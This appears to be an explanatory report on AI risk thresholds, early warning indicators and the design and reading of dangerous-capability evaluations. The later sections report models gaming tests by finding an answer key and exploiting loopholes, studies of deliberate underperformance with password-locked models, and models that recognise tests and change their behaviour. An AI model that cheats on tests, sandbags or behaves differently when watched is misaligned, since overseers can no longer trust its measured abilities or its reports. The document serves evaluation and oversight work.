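The model has the same abilities in all three rows. A developer could run excellent tests and still set its threshold in the wrong place because it misjudged how many people were trying or how often they succeeded.

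Two developers with the same tolerance and the same evidence could also reach opposite decisions about the same model if one applies the tolerance to the total risk and the other only to the increase. If the model may add 1 in 10,000 to the risk, the original baseline allows a sixfold rise in the chance of success, and the higher baseline allows a 1.5-fold rise. When the tolerance covered the total risk, the higher baseline allowed no rise.

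Errors of this size are realistic. Raman and colleagues cite estimates by Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, that an accidental release from a laboratory could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. The high end of that range is 23 times the low end, and other experts strongly disputed the assumptions behind the estimates. Deliberate attacks are even harder to estimate because the people planning them hide their plans.

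### The Berkeley recommendations

Given this uncertainty, Raman and colleagues recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety. They would draw the line at a *substantial* increase in danger, before it becomes severe. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they consider the risk intolerable if a model does any of the following at any relevant stage of an attack:

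- It raises an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points.
- It raises the accuracy, completeness or another important quality of an attack plan by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale.
- It takes a non-expert at least halfway to expert performance, provided that the gain is at least 10 points.

Testers would usually measure these gains in an uplift study, which compares people who have the model and the internet with people who have only the internet. The halfway mark leaves room for error before novices reach expert level, an outcome Raman and colleagues treat as severe. The 25 points roughly match a warning line Anthropic was using at the time. Raman and colleagues call these recommendations provisional, and would ideally combine thresholds with an explicit risk tolerance and an estimate of likelihood.

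The invented example shows why that would help. If a model raises the chance of completing one stage from 50% to 75%, and the other stages stay the same, the whole attack becomes 1.5 times as likely to succeed. The same 25-point gain from 5% to 30% makes the attack six times as likely to succeed, which is over the fivefold limit. A much smaller gain could also exceed the limit if very few attackers currently get past that stage.

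Another Berkeley limit concerns models that deceive their testers. Raman and colleagues don't think anyone can yet detect such deception reliably, so they propose limiting an ability that a deceptive model would need, which is telling tests from real use. They set the limit at 60% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. A model that reaches 60% might be able to hide dangerous abilities during tests, so the developer should stop scaling it up unless there is strong evidence that its goals are safe.

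The researchers are less confident in this figure and note that a deceptive model could deliberately answer at random to stay at 50%. The size of the test also matters, since a model guessing on only 20 questions would score 60% or higher about a quarter of the time. Raman and colleagues advise evaluators to run a larger study whenever the margin of error overlaps any threshold.

They don't want every measurable increase to count as intolerable, because that would punish the developers who measure most carefully. A small increase should lead to further tests instead. They would set some thresholds without taking safeguards into account, because users can often talk a model out of its restrictions or remove them by further training. They also suggest it may make sense to draw a firm line earlier for weapons of mass destruction than for cyberattacks, because software companies can issue a patch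 fairly quickly, but physical defences against a disease take much longer.

The report also covers slower harms, including discrimination and job losses, which most company frameworks leave out, though its numbers for these harms are less developed. Raman and colleagues note that a ratio of 0.8 to 1.2 between the outcomes of different groups typically indicates little disparity, but their example threshold for misinformation still has "x%" and "y%" instead of figures.

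### Whether anyone can quantify the risk

Campos and colleagues make the strongest case for stating risk tolerance in numbers. A developer that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, and its choice of safeguards roughly implies that level, but outsiders can't easily work it out. Without a stated tolerance, the risk can also gradually rise as models improve and the safeguards become less adequate. They acknowledge that numerical links like the one in their Cybench example are still hard to establish, and that better methods have to come first.

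Koessler and colleagues agree that companies should limit risk, but wouldn't yet base decisions mainly on risk estimates. There are few past incidents to learn from and little understanding of why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set a risk tolerance, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. A risk estimate above the tolerance could still oblige a company to tell its board or regulator, or to run more tests. Risk estimates should carry more weight as they improve.

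Developers give different reasons for defining red lines in words rather than numbers. Meta writes that the path to a catastrophe involves many factors outside the model, and that experts disagree considerably about how AI will develop. Some of this uncertainty can still count against a model, because a new catastrophic risk that Meta can't adequately estimate may contribute to a Critical rating. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which tests would be decisive.

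Anthropic reached this position after trying preset capability levels in its earlier policy. In February 2026, it said those levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had crossed it.

Anthropic's main example was biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic put the stronger safeguards in place as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act.

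This is a problem for both sides of the dispute. Koessler and colleagues favour capability thresholds for now, largely because tests are more reliable than estimates of risk, but Anthropic's experience suggests that this advantage shrinks as a model approaches the threshold. Raman and colleagues want thresholds clear enough for different evaluators to reach the same verdict, but Anthropic couldn't reach one about its own models. A numerical risk estimate wouldn't have removed the ambiguity, though, because it would have had to draw on the same inconclusive trial.

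Numbers could have made it easier to decide what to do. In the invented example, the limit is a fivefold increase in the chance of success, and a study might find that a model raises that chance twofold to eightfold. A developer that had promised to act on the upper end of the range would have to add safeguards, even without knowing whether the model had crossed the line. The developer would also have had to publish its assumption of 20 attempts a year, so a government agency that knew of 200 could have told it that the limit was wrong. Current estimates seem far too weak to justify a release by themselves, but they can show a developer which assumptions it most needs to check.

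## Choosing early warning indicators

A red line helps only if the developer learns that a model is approaching it in time to act. Strong safeguards can take months to build, and a developer that tests only for the line itself will find out after a model has crossed it. The developer therefore needs early warning indicators as well.

### What makes an indicator useful

Suppose again that the risk is a criminal gang using a model to shut down a hospital's computers. A useful indicator has to rise well before the model could make that attack succeed. It also has to measure something the gang needs help with, such as getting from one hacked laptop to the rest of the network. The test must be practical to run on every important version of the model. It must also include tasks that models can't yet solve, because if every model scores 98%, nobody can tell how much better the newest one is.

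Few tests do well on all of these points, as four invented candidates show:

| Possible indicator | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam on computer security | Costs little; scores rise early | Weak link to a real attack; models soon answer almost everything correctly |
| Simulated networks that take a skilled person between an hour and several days to break into | Matches a step in the threat model; harder networks leave room for improvement | Experts must build the networks and keep the solutions secret |
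| Full attack on a copy of a hospital's network | Very close to the real harm | Expensive; a model succeeds only when it is already at the red line |
| Number of accounts closed for attempted ransomware | Reflects what criminals actually do | Available only after release; depends on how well the developer detects misuse |

The simulated networks would probably make the best main indicator, with the exam as a first check that takes little effort to run. The full attack is better suited to confirming whether a model has crossed the red line.

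### Tests, forecasts and signs from real use

A developer needs a series of capability test results to see how fast models are improving, because a single test shows only what one model can do at one time. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models' success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rises from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%. Someone who saw only the second figure might expect models to stay mediocre at these tasks for a while.

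Forecasts extend the series to models that don't exist yet. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to forecast before each training run how likely the model was to reach the next safety level. By 2025, it was asking its testers to estimate how much scores would rise from further training and better elicitation before the next full round of tests. Anthropic called these estimates informal and hoped to improve them until it could rely on them for judgements about risk. Until then, forecasts are more useful for deciding when to test next than for deciding that a model is safe.

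Developers can also learn from how people use a released model. Google DeepMind's risk assessments include evidence from monitoring after release, including any incidents found. Monitoring can reveal an ability that the tests missed, but the warning may come after somebody has been hurt. A month without detected incidents is also hard to interpret, since it could mean that nobody is misusing the model or that the filters aren't catching the misuse.

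Automated AI research is an unusual case because the company is the main user. Google DeepMind expects that outsiders may work much harder than its own testers to draw out other dangerous abilities, but it doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it may use its own progress at speeding up research as evidence. One of its critical levels applies to a model that "has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially, so staff could confirm that a model had reached this level only after the acceleration had happened. An early indicator for this level would have to track something that changes sooner, such as the kinds of research tasks engineers give the model.

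### Green, yellow and red zones

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI give a standing instruction for each warning level. In their scheme, a red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line, the early warning indicator, is a concrete threat scenario that could contribute to it. Analysts identify both using E-T-C analysis.

For the hospital, the red line might be an attack that shuts down its computers. The yellow line might be a scenario in which a gang with rented servers and few skilled hackers uses the model to get into a protected network. The two lines create three zones, and Shanghai AI Lab describes what a developer should do in each:

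| Zone | Position of the model | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Has not crossed the yellow line | Routine deployment, with continuous monitoring |
| Yellow | Has crossed the yellow line but not the red line | Stronger mitigations and controlled deployment |
| Red | Has crossed the red line | Suspend development, deployment or both until the developer has adequately reduced the risk |

The scheme makes clear what each result requires. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger protections straight away, not only further discussion.

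The zones show only roughly how close a model is to the red line. A model that has just crossed the yellow line gets the same colour as one that has almost reached the red line, although the second calls for much more urgent work. A developer using the scheme would need to record the model's distance from the red line as well as its colour.

Test results don't always show which zone a model belongs in. Shanghai AI Lab placed the models it tested in 2025 in the green and yellow zones, but for biological and chemical risks it couldn't rule out the yellow zone for most of them. A framework should specify in advance what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if the company couldn't show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it would treat the model as having passed it.

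Some risks don't fit the zones. Shanghai AI Lab tested whether several models would work together to commit fraud but didn't assign the results to a zone. It treats collusion as a systemic risk, which analysts can't assess just by relating a model's capability to its risk.

### Google DeepMind's tracked levels

Google DeepMind uses early warning evaluations to estimate how close a model is to a critical capability level. Testers base these evaluations on the company's threat scenarios. They try to give the model suitable software tools and extra computing time, because users will build systems around the model that are more capable than the model alone.

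To decide whether a later version needs another full assessment, staff first look at features such as the model's size and general benchmark scores. They may also run lighter versions of the early warning evaluations to confirm that the model is still below the relevant levels.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind added *tracked capability levels* to spot and evaluate less extreme risks sooner, according to a note added that month to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). Of the two levels so far, one covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". The other covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to discover and use details of the setting it is running in.

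It is easy to mistake a tracked level for an alert threshold, since both come before a critical level:

| | Alert threshold | Tracked level | Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it marks | A model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment | A model could cause significant harm without mitigations | A model could cause severe harm without mitigations |
| Where it applies | Every critical level | Weapons; stealth and situational awareness | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research |
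| What follows | Closer assessment and a response plan | Assessment of the remaining risk, with mitigations in proportion | The same kind of assessment, supported by a safety case and a recommended level of security |

The tracked level for weapons can also serve as a warning, because it involves the same kind of attacker as the critical level but less harm. But the tracked level for stealth may give little warning of the critical levels for research, because a model could become good at evading oversight without becoming good at AI research.

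*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, welcomes the tracked levels as good practice but criticises their definitions. Google DeepMind doesn't explain how "significant" harm from weapons differs from "severe" harm. Its stealth level applies when the company "cannot rule out" that a model could significantly undermine human control, but the framework doesn't specify which tests would decide this. These are serious weaknesses, since two careful teams could disagree about whether a model had reached a tracked level. The framework also has no tracked levels for cyberattacks or manipulation, though Google DeepMind says it may add more.

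### Calculating the safety margin

An alert threshold has to be far enough below the red line to allow for both the gap between tests and the time needed to respond. Anthropic tried to guarantee this in 2023 by measuring growth in *effective compute*, roughly the computing power a model would have needed to reach its performance if training methods hadn't improved.

Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. It would also test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. The tests were meant to trigger while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the real danger. If a model narrowly passed as safe, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test and a further 1.5-fold while the testers worked.

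Anthropic built some of this caution into its scoring. In its autonomy tests, a model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, because Anthropic thought further work could easily raise such a low success rate. Passing half the tasks was enough to trigger the early warning.

Anthropic replaced these rules in October 2024. It had found that testing every three months forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods, so it extended the interval to six months. It also dropped the sixfold buffer, which it couldn't reliably measure.

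A developer can still estimate a margin, even if it can't guarantee one. In a hypothetical example, the red line is the ability to complete tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, a measure similar to METR's. The developer tests every three months and needs two months to put safeguards in place. With the best elicitation, the model could complete tasks 1.5 times as long as those it completes in the developer's tests.

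In the worst case, the model falls just short of the alert threshold on the day of a test. The developer discovers the problem at the next test, three months later, and finishes the safeguards two months after that. The lead time is therefore five months, and the formula is:

alert threshold = red line ÷ (2^(lead time ÷ doubling time) × elicitation factor)

If ability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(5/4), or about 2.38, during the lead time. Multiplying by 1.5 for elicitation gives 3.57, and 40 hours divided by 3.57 is about 11 hours. If ability doubles every seven months, the same calculation gives about 16 hours.

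| Time | Event | Test result if ability doubles every 4 months | Test result if ability doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The model narrowly misses the alert threshold | 11.2 hours | 16.3 hours |
| Month 3 | The next test triggers the alarm | 18.9 hours | 21.9 hours |
| Month 5 | The safeguards are ready | 26.7 hours | 26.7 hours |

A model with a result of 26.7 hours could complete 40-hour tasks with the best elicitation, so the safeguards take effect just in time.

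Under the formula, longer delays require a lower alert threshold. With a four-month doubling time, testing every six months instead of every three would lower the threshold from about 11 hours to 6.7. If the developer had already built the safeguards and could switch them on immediately, the threshold could rise to nearly 16 hours. Preparing safeguards early therefore lets a developer advance its models further before an alert interrupts the work.

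### When growth is uneven

The calculation assumes smooth growth at a known rate. Suppose the developer expects ability to double every seven months and sets the threshold at 16 hours, but the real doubling time is four months. A model that narrowly misses the threshold could then reach the red line, with the best elicitation, in just under three months, before the next test.

Sudden jumps in capability are worse because they can take a developer from no alarm to a crossed red line in a single step, even if it has calculated the doubling time carefully. For example, if one model scores 11 hours and its successor can handle tasks three times as long, the successor would score 33 hours and could reach about 50 with the best elicitation. A new technique for using an existing model could have a similar effect without any new training.

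Testing during training helps with the first kind of jump, because the developer can detect it before the model is finished. Limiting the size of the next step also helps. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if a model was just below a threshold, the official responsible for the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place. For the formula, it seems wise to use the fastest doubling time that recent evidence supports and add a margin for surprises.

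### False alarms and missed alarms

A lower alert threshold reduces the chance of missing a dangerous model, but it also means stopping work more often for harmless ones. Each false alarm may require weeks of testing, and after enough of them staff may stop taking the alarms seriously. Still, missing a dangerous model could mean releasing it to millions of people, which is a good reason to accept some false alarms, especially if the developer can check them quickly.

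A company can run a simple test first and a thorough evaluation only if the simple test gives a warning. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed this and gave a multiple-choice test as an example of the first stage. Suppose a company produces 20 model versions in a year and only one is close to a red line. If the simple test correctly flags that one and wrongly flags a fifth of the others, the company needs about five thorough evaluations instead of 20. But if the simple test misses that version, nobody runs the thorough evaluation on it, so the simple test should be easy to trigger.

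Missed alarms often have causes that a lower threshold won't fix, such as weak elicitation. Safety training can also make a model look less able than it is, because a model that refuses a dangerous task may still know how to do it. Anthropic therefore required tests on versions without the safety mechanisms that could hide an ability. Some models can also tell tests from real use and change their behaviour, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the press release for an assessment by more than 100 experts. A low score from such a model is therefore weaker evidence of safety.

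Anthropic's 2023 policy also covered warning signs found after a model's release. If a released model turned out to pass tests it had seemed to fail, the company would stop offering it to new customers and look for serious risks among existing uses. The company expected that its safety buffer would usually make a full withdrawal unnecessary. A buffer therefore has some value even when testers miss a warning sign, because the model may not yet have dangerous capabilities when they find the mistake.

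### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Companies choose their own tests, so their results are hard to compare. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform applies the same benchmarks to models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

For each domain, the platform gives a model a capability score and a safety score, which measures things such as whether the model refuses harmful requests. A Risk Index takes both scores into account, so a capable model with good protections can have a lower index than a weaker model with poor ones.

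The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, tracked the highest Risk Index any model had reached so far. Over a year, this record rose by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biological risks, 17% in chemical risks and 50% in loss of control. One badly protected model can raise the record, and safer models released later can't lower it. The figures therefore describe the riskiest models, and the typical model's Risk Index may have changed much less.

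The GPT and Claude families had consistently low risk indices in every domain. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models became riskier and then improved in cyber offence, biology and chemistry. Grok's index rose sharply for loss of control, and Hunyuan's rose steeply for biological risks. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were much more capable than other models but about as safe.

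The safety scores showed large gaps. Only 15% of models refused more than 80% of one set of harmful biology questions, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. On a test of 31 methods for getting around a model's restrictions, only 40% of models scored above 80 out of 100. Concordia AI also treats honesty as an early warning indicator for loss of control, because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Only four models scored above 80 on its honesty test, and 30% scored below 50.

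Publishing the same measurements for many developers lets outsiders spot trends that a single company might not see or report. The Risk Index has no natural unit, so a 50% rise doesn't mean that a catastrophe has become 50% more likely. The index can also stay low while the danger grows. If a model becomes far more capable while its refusals improve, the index may barely change, but anyone who gets past those refusals will get much more help than before. A developer should therefore track the capability score separately and base its early warning on that score.

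### When an indicator reaches its ceiling

Concordia AI's figures also show how quickly a test can stop being useful. The table gives the best scores on three cyber benchmarks at the start and end of the year that the first report covered.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Earlier best | Later best | Points left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge relevant to cyberattacks | 68.9 | 88.0 | 12.0 |
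| CyberSecEval 2 | Exploiting software flaws | 55.4 | 91.7 | 8.3 |
| Cybench | Hacking challenges | 25.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 |

The best score on the test of exploiting software flaws rose by 36 points in a year and is now only eight points below the maximum, so the test can't measure another gain of that size. Small differences near the top may also come from badly written questions or chance. Cybench had much more room for improvement at the time, but models have improved a lot since 2025, so a developer would need to check current scores before relying on it.

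A comparison with human experts can stop being useful in the same way. Four models had already beaten experts at finding mistakes in biological laboratory procedures, so expert performance on that test could no longer serve as an early warning threshold. The result also didn't prove that the models could help a novice make a weapon, which left the same ambiguity that Anthropic had met in biology.

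Developers should introduce a harder test before models approach the maximum score on the old one, and run both on the same models for a while so that analysts can relate the two sets of scores. Measuring ability by the length of tasks a model can complete avoids a fixed maximum of 100%, but the test still needs tasks that are long enough. In the invented example, a test whose longest task takes 12 hours couldn't reliably show whether a model had reached an alert threshold of 16 hours. If no suitable test exists, the cautious course is to follow Anthropic's 2025 rule and treat the model as though it had passed the threshold.

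### Moving a threshold after a model passes it

Sometimes a model passes an alert threshold, and the developer investigates and finds that the threshold was too low. Google DeepMind may then raise it. Anthropic's 2023 rules were stricter. If the safeguards for the next level weren't ready, the company had to pause training while it investigated, then design new tests and update its policy before training could continue. The pause gave the company a reason to set the threshold carefully, and the published update let outsiders see the change.

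Anthropic later turned one of its main thresholds into a warning. In 2023, a model that could pass half of a set of autonomy tasks, each taking an expert about two to eight hours, would have required stronger safeguards. From October 2024, reaching that kind of ability led to more testing and faster preparation instead. Anthropic said it no longer thought that abilities at the level it had first considered needed the stronger safeguards. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a threshold has moved if they never knew which score would trigger it.

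The safety margin formula provides a way to judge such changes. A developer can justify a higher alert threshold by showing that one of the formula's inputs has changed: growth has slowed, tests have become more frequent, safeguards will be ready sooner, or the elicitation gap has narrowed. New evidence about the threat could also justify moving the red line. If the only change is that a model has reached the threshold, the developer has no reason to raise it.

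## Running the evaluation and reading the result

Once a developer has chosen its indicators and thresholds, testers have to establish where a particular model stands. They work in roughly this order:

1. They choose tasks that stand in for a step in the threat model. The gang that wants to shut down a hospital struggles to get from one hacked laptop to the rest of the network, so the testers build practice networks with that obstacle in them.
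2. They fix the pass mark, the number of runs and the time limit before anyone sees a score.
3. They elicit the model's best performance, with the tools and instructions that a determined attacker would use.
4. They test one version of the model with its safeguards and another without them.
5. They compare the results with what people achieve without the model.
6. They write down what the result allows the developer to conclude, and for how long.

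Testers who choose the pass mark after seeing the scores can justify almost any verdict. Choosing it beforehand is also hard, because someone has to decide which score corresponds to real danger. For biological weapons, developers can use human expert performance as the pass mark, according to the Frontier Model Forum's report on industry testing practices, *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). If a novice using the model performs well below expert level on an important laboratory task, the developer takes this as evidence that the task is still an obstacle for attackers. This assumes that the danger begins only near expert level, whereas the Berkeley researchers would set the mark halfway to that level.

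Testing a model without safeguards shows what it can do, which is what a capability threshold refers to. Testing it with safeguards shows how much of that ability a user can reach, which helps estimate the residual risk. A company that publishes only the results with safeguards can make a model look much safer than it will be once somebody bypasses the safeguards.

The meaning of a result also depends on the baseline. If 40% of novices complete a task with the model's help and 35% complete it with an internet search alone, the model has raised the success rate by only five percentage points. The comparison is fair only if both groups have similar expertise, the same time and the same reward for success.

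### Getting the model's best performance

A model can fail an evaluation because it lacks the ability being tested, or because the tester wrote a clumsy prompt or gave it a broken tool. Testers therefore have to find out why it failed. Only a lack of ability is reassuring, since an attacker could quickly fix the prompt or the tool.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends matching the effort in an evaluation to the attacker in the threat model. A lone novice would probably use common tricks for getting past a model's refusals, while a government agency that had stolen the weights could train the refusals away. Developers therefore keep versions of their models that rarely refuse, and sometimes give them extra training in the dangerous subject.

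People also keep finding better ways to use a model after its release, often quickly. The Forum suggests leaving a margin for this or giving the result an expiry date. The test supports a conclusion such as "this model couldn't cross our practice networks in March, with the tools available then", but not the broader claim that the model is safe.

### Benchmarks, experts and trials

Testers have three main methods, which differ greatly in cost:

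| Method | Cost and speed | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark | Low cost; often finished within days | Whether a model is better than earlier ones | Only an indirect link to real harm |
| Expert red teaming | Specialists' time; longer than a benchmark | Whether a skilled person can get dangerous help, including kinds that nobody had listed | Depends heavily on who does the testing |
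| Controlled uplift study | Most expensive; may finish after newer models appear | How much more people achieve with the model than without it | Few participants, and a harmless stand-in for the real task |

Developers don't need all three for every model. According to the Forum, they can start by comparing a new model with earlier ones on benchmarks. If it scores consistently below a model they have already judged safe without safeguards, they can stop there. Otherwise they test the model on a bottleneck, an ability whose absence currently prevents most attacks. These tests take a few days to a couple of weeks. If the model gets past every bottleneck they can identify, they may simulate a large part of the attack from beginning to end.

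A bottleneck test can mislead if the experts chose the wrong bottleneck. It also usually covers one model at a time, although an attacker could use one model to plan and another to handle the details.

Uplift studies come closest to measuring how much a model would help a real attacker. They may still overstate the danger, because the organisers give participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, all of which a real attacker would have to find. They may also understate it if the sample is too small to reveal a real effect. Because these studies take so many resources, the Forum suggests running them periodically rather than for every release. Developers can then use the results to help decide what score on a quicker test should cause concern.

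### Why ruling out an ability takes more evidence

One success in a fair test shows that a model can do a task, but one failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might have succeeded on the next attempt.

If the true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers can exclude, at 95% confidence, any rate that would produce that many failures less than 5% of the time. For ten runs, this excludes rates above about 26%, the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05. A model that fails all ten runs might therefore still succeed in a quarter of attempts.

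| Runs without a success | Highest success rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

As a rule of thumb, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of runs. Excluding a rate of 5% takes 59 runs, which is easy for a quiz but very expensive for an attack that takes days to simulate.

Low success rates matter because attackers can try again. A gang that makes 50 attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, provided that its failures don't expose it. A test result also applies only to the task and elicitation that the testers used, so 59 failures with a poor prompt are very little evidence of how the model would perform with a good one.

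Uplift studies have a similar problem. In a hypothetical trial with 20 novices in each group, 5 succeed with the internet alone and 7 with the internet and the model. The gain is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −18 to +38. The model might give no help, or its uplift might exceed the Berkeley limit of 25 points. The developer would need about 58 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 50%.

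### When the developer cannot rule it out

Many results fall between a clear yes and a clear no. Suppose the pass mark on the practice networks is a success rate of 20%, and the testers can afford 20 runs:

| Successes in 20 runs | What the testers can say at 95% confidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The true rate is below 14% | Below the mark |
| 1 | The true rate is below 22% | Cannot rule it out |
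| 7 | The true rate is above 18% | Cannot rule it out |
| 8 | The true rate is above 22% | Above the mark |

A result of one to seven successes is inconclusive. A developer can then apply the safeguards for the higher level as a precaution and keep testing, perhaps while it releases the model to a limited group.

Under a precautionary rule, safeguards begin when the developer can no longer show that the model lacks the ability. The threshold in practice therefore depends on how much the developer tested, as well as on what the model can do. A model with a true success rate of 5%, far below the 20% threshold, has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 runs, which would trigger the safeguards. With 100 runs, the testers could rule out a 20% rate after as many as 13 successes, so the same model would almost never trigger them.

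A developer that finds the safeguards burdensome therefore has a good reason to run more tests. But it could also do a poor job of eliciting the model's capabilities and get no successes, so the rule works only if the developer has to show how hard it tried to elicit them.

A precautionary verdict also reveals less about the model. OpenAI first announced that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and weeks later that Astra had them. In the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI states that the model meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, according to thezvi's review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. "Meets" and "cannot rule out" may lead to the same safeguards, but only the first is a finding about what the model can do. A developer that applies safeguards and then stops testing won't know whether the model is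 just short of the line or far beyond it, and it will need that information at the next threshold. It should at least publish which verdict it reached.

### Flawed tasks and cheating

More runs don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. A common fault is contamination, where a model has seen the questions or answers in training. A capable model can also find the answers during the test. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had done this on BrowseComp, a test of web research. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model noticed that the questions looked like test questions, guessed which test they came from, found the answer key and used it. Its research skills were real, but its score no longer measured how well it could answer the questions.

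Cheating can make a result impossible to interpret. METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks to find the length of task it could complete half the time. The model exploited loopholes more often than any public model METR had tested, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The estimate was 11.3 hours if runs with cheating counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. Leaving those runs out removed some of the most informative tasks. METR didn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

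The lower result would barely have crossed the alert threshold in the last section's invented example, which was about 11 hours, and the higher result would have been far past the red line of 40 hours. Testers should therefore decide how to score cheating when they set the pass mark. Counting it as failure is reasonable for measuring honest work, but a model that passes a security test by cheating may be showing the skill that the testers are worried about.

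### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging produces the opposite error, because the model hides an ability it has. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report discusses the possibility of a model doing this to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic studied whether testers would notice a model underperforming on purpose. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models. It trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to distract the investigators.

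A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three harmless models as sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

Yet training on a single correct answer from the relevant test was enough to make the sandbagging models show their full ability. The scores of some harmless models rose too, which made it hard to tell which models had been sandbagging. This is less of a problem for a developer than it seems, because the developer needs to know what the model can do and can get the higher score without proving that the model was sandbagging. The rise in harmless models' scores also suggests that ordinary elicitation leaves some ability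 undiscovered.

Taylor and colleagues warn that models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than models that learn to underperform on their own. They also tested only one base model and used questions with clear right answers. On harder tasks, testers may not have correct answers to train on. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* describes a later study that used weaker models as teachers for this reason. Training the model to imitate the teacher's answers and then training it with rewards recovered 88% to 99% of full performance. Training with rewards alone mostly failed because the model learned to write convincing wrong answers.

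### Models that recognise the test

A model may also behave differently because it can tell that it is in a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best. This shows that models can tell the difference when asked, but not how often they think about it unprompted.

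Counting remarks such as "this seems to be a test" gives only a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test, because it can do so without mentioning it. Anthropic examined Claude's internal activity and found signs of recognition in about 26% of problems from one coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI investigated this in September 2025. They had trained models not to take covert actions, which reduced such actions in tests but also made the models more aware of their situation. The researchers then altered the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, covert behaviour rose when the researchers suppressed thoughts about being in a test and fell when they inserted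 such thoughts. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from recognising the test. Because the researchers intervened in the reasoning, the experiment is good evidence that this recognition affects covert behaviour, but it doesn't measure how often models act covertly in ordinary use.

Anthropic obtained a similar result by suppressing activity related to test awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, bad behaviour increased in some cases, but the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Test awareness therefore explained only part of its good record.

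In November 2026, peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* tested the effect of adding one sentence to a coding task that tempts models to cheat, saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the sentence, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

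OpenAI has found models behaving worse in tests than in real use, the reverse of what the evidence above suggests. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. The test checked whether a model respects warnings it meets while working. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

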